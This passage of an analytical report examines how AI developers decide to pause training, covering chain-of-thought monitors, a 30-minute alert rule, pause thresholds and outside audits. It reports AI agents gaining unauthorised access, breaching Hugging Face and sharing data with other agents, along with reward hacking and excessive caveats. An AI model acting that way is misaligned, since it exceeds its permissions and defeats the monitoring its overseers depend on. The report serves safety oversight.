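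The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A trigger that counts all unauthorised messages would not detect this increase. For example, if the share of episodes with an unauthorised message stays at 1% but the serious share of those grows from 2% to 20%, serious cases become ten times as common.

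OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Before the incident, it monitored many of its frontier training runs but not the evaluations involved. For the retrospective review, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. The review is therefore useful as an account of what happened, but weaker as evidence of how well OpenAI would detect new kinds of behaviour.

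### OpenAI's two-week pause

OpenAI paused research in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over such risks.

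On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to test and strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, while it ran smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. The company said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, but didn't say what evidence would be enough.

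The pause resulted partly from a preset rule. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. But people still had to decide whether Astra had reached that level, and OpenAI describes the evidence as preliminary. Its post presents the pause as a decision to take the time it needed, and also cites the Hugging Face incident and rapid progress in its research. According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

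A capability threshold also differs in kind from the triggers in the earlier sections. A well-behaved model could cross it by being very good at hacking computers, while a model that hacks its reward in every episode would not if it had little skill in cybersecurity.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new monitoring comes closer to a hard stop triggered by behaviour. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its detectors and automated investigators finding concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

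The two half-hours add up to at most an hour, or 12 more training steps at five minutes each. In the earlier illustrative run, where the odds of a hack doubled every 10 steps, 12 steps would multiply those odds by 2.3.

The rule makes pausing the default. On 27 June, the on-call staff could let the evaluation continue because they thought stopping it was unnecessary. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false, which it wasn't. But the rule would have made a difference only if the system had given that alert the highest priority, so its effect depends heavily on which alerts OpenAI assigns that priority.

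People still carry out the pause. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations when nobody responds to a page, and its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. It also plans severity-based thresholds for reinforcement learning runs, which would determine whether to contain a problem immediately, address it during training or leave it until the next run. The plan doesn't include numerical values for these thresholds.

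The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it also covers all other tool use. The estimated overhead is roughly 20% of the inference compute that OpenAI monitors, though it varies widely between workloads. This is much more compute than a KL estimate needs, but a developer can't detect from KL divergence that an agent has broken into a server.

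OpenAI is changing its rewards too, by expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Gans and Holden's argument that agents should get credit for stopping supports this approach. Such rewards reduce the gain from cheating on impossible tasks, which both companies identify as a cause of misbehaviour.

### Faults that reached users

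OpenAI released the overly agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite some testers' doubts, then rolled the product back three days later, after the fault had reached users. If someone had thought to build one, a held-out judge that scored agreement with users' false claims could have provided a trigger.

The "goblin" habit, which came from rewards for a "Nerdy" personality, took longer to trace because it did little visible harm. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the "goblin" mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average for other responses. A developer who compared word frequencies between personalities would have found the source easily, but averaging over all responses diluted the effect.

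Simple signals, such as a count of unusual words or a small test of false claims, might have been enough to detect the two faults. But OpenAI would have had to know what to look for, or compare a broad range of the new model's responses with the old one's.

### Google, Meta and Chinese developers

Google and Meta have given outside evaluators some access. Both took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in the pilot behind *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The report assesses misalignment risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. A company can take part in such an assessment without disclosing when a training run went wrong or how it responded.

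Some Chinese developers have described specific failures in their technical reports, such as the copied bug fixes at Alibaba, the misleading helpfulness reward at DeepSeek and the collapsed test run at Ant Group. The reports describe repairs and changes to the training recipe, which help other developers avoid the same flaws, but they don't give a threshold for stopping a run.

### What set off each stop

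The table compares the main cases during training and internal evaluation.

| Case | What prompted action | Delay | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reward hacking | Found late in training | No stop described |
| Mythos Preview, February 2026 | Notes to a reviewer, excessive caveats | At most three days of training | Rollback, changed environments |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Flawed environments, reasoning exposed to rewards | Not disclosed | Month-long freeze on changes |
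| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Bug in a supervised dataset | Not disclosed | Restart from before the dataset |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Unauthorised access in evaluations | Months for the earliest incident | Higher-risk environments paused |
| OpenAI's research model | Agents' activity on internal systems | About eight weeks | Evaluations stopped, weights quarantined |
| OpenAI's latest models | The July incident, Astra's capabilities | Not disclosed | Two-week pause, largest run on hold |

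KL divergence and ensemble disagreement don't appear in the second column. When the companies explain their most serious interventions, they describe what the model did. They may still use both measures. For example, engineers may routinely stop failing runs because of KL spikes without considering it worth a public statement, and neither company publishes its KL settings for current models.

The fully automatic stops that developers describe act on a smaller scale than a whole run. Anthropic's classifier blocks an action and ends a single task without waiting for a person. People still decide whether to stop a whole run, where a false alarm is much more expensive.

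### Calls for rules that outsiders can check

The blogger Thezvi wants AI companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because a commitment made in advance is of little use otherwise. Thezvi accepts that a company may relax a rule if it has good evidence, but thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher, especially when the rule is about to apply. Thezvi also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release and when.

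Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It rolled back Mythos Preview in the same month. The rollback is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up training progress without a public rule requiring it, but outsiders can't predict when it will do so again.

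Anthropic's public statements were also hard to interpret at the time. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The two statements may be compatible if the first referred to a pause in all reinforcement learning, but a reader on 19 August would probably not have guessed that part of Anthropic's training had stopped or was about to.

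Anthropic describes pacing within a company as a series of decisions to put safety before speed. It distinguishes this from pacing across companies, for which it wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. Some of its senior leaders signed a letter calling for greater coordination. OpenAI says it will revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment, and intends to involve outside organisations.

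It is reasonable to leave some decisions to people. Developers probably had no rule against notes to an absent reviewer before Mythos Preview began writing them, and a strict numerical trigger may cause many unnecessary stops. But the events of 27 June are a strong argument against relying on judgement alone. A fixed default can be combined with judgement if people can add reasons to stop but need good evidence to continue after a serious alert.

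Outside review can test whether a company's account of an incident is accurate. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents independently. METR gets broad access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR and Redwood Research have already published a report on the models' behaviour in OpenAI's incident. Both investigations concern particular incidents, so they don't provide a regular check on decisions to stop or continue a run.

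The 30-minute rule would be easier to check than most of these decisions. An auditor with access to the alert log could see how many highest-priority alerts staff had failed to disprove in time, and whether the activity stopped each time. The auditor would also need to sample lower-priority alerts, since a company could avoid pauses by classifying serious problems as minor ones.
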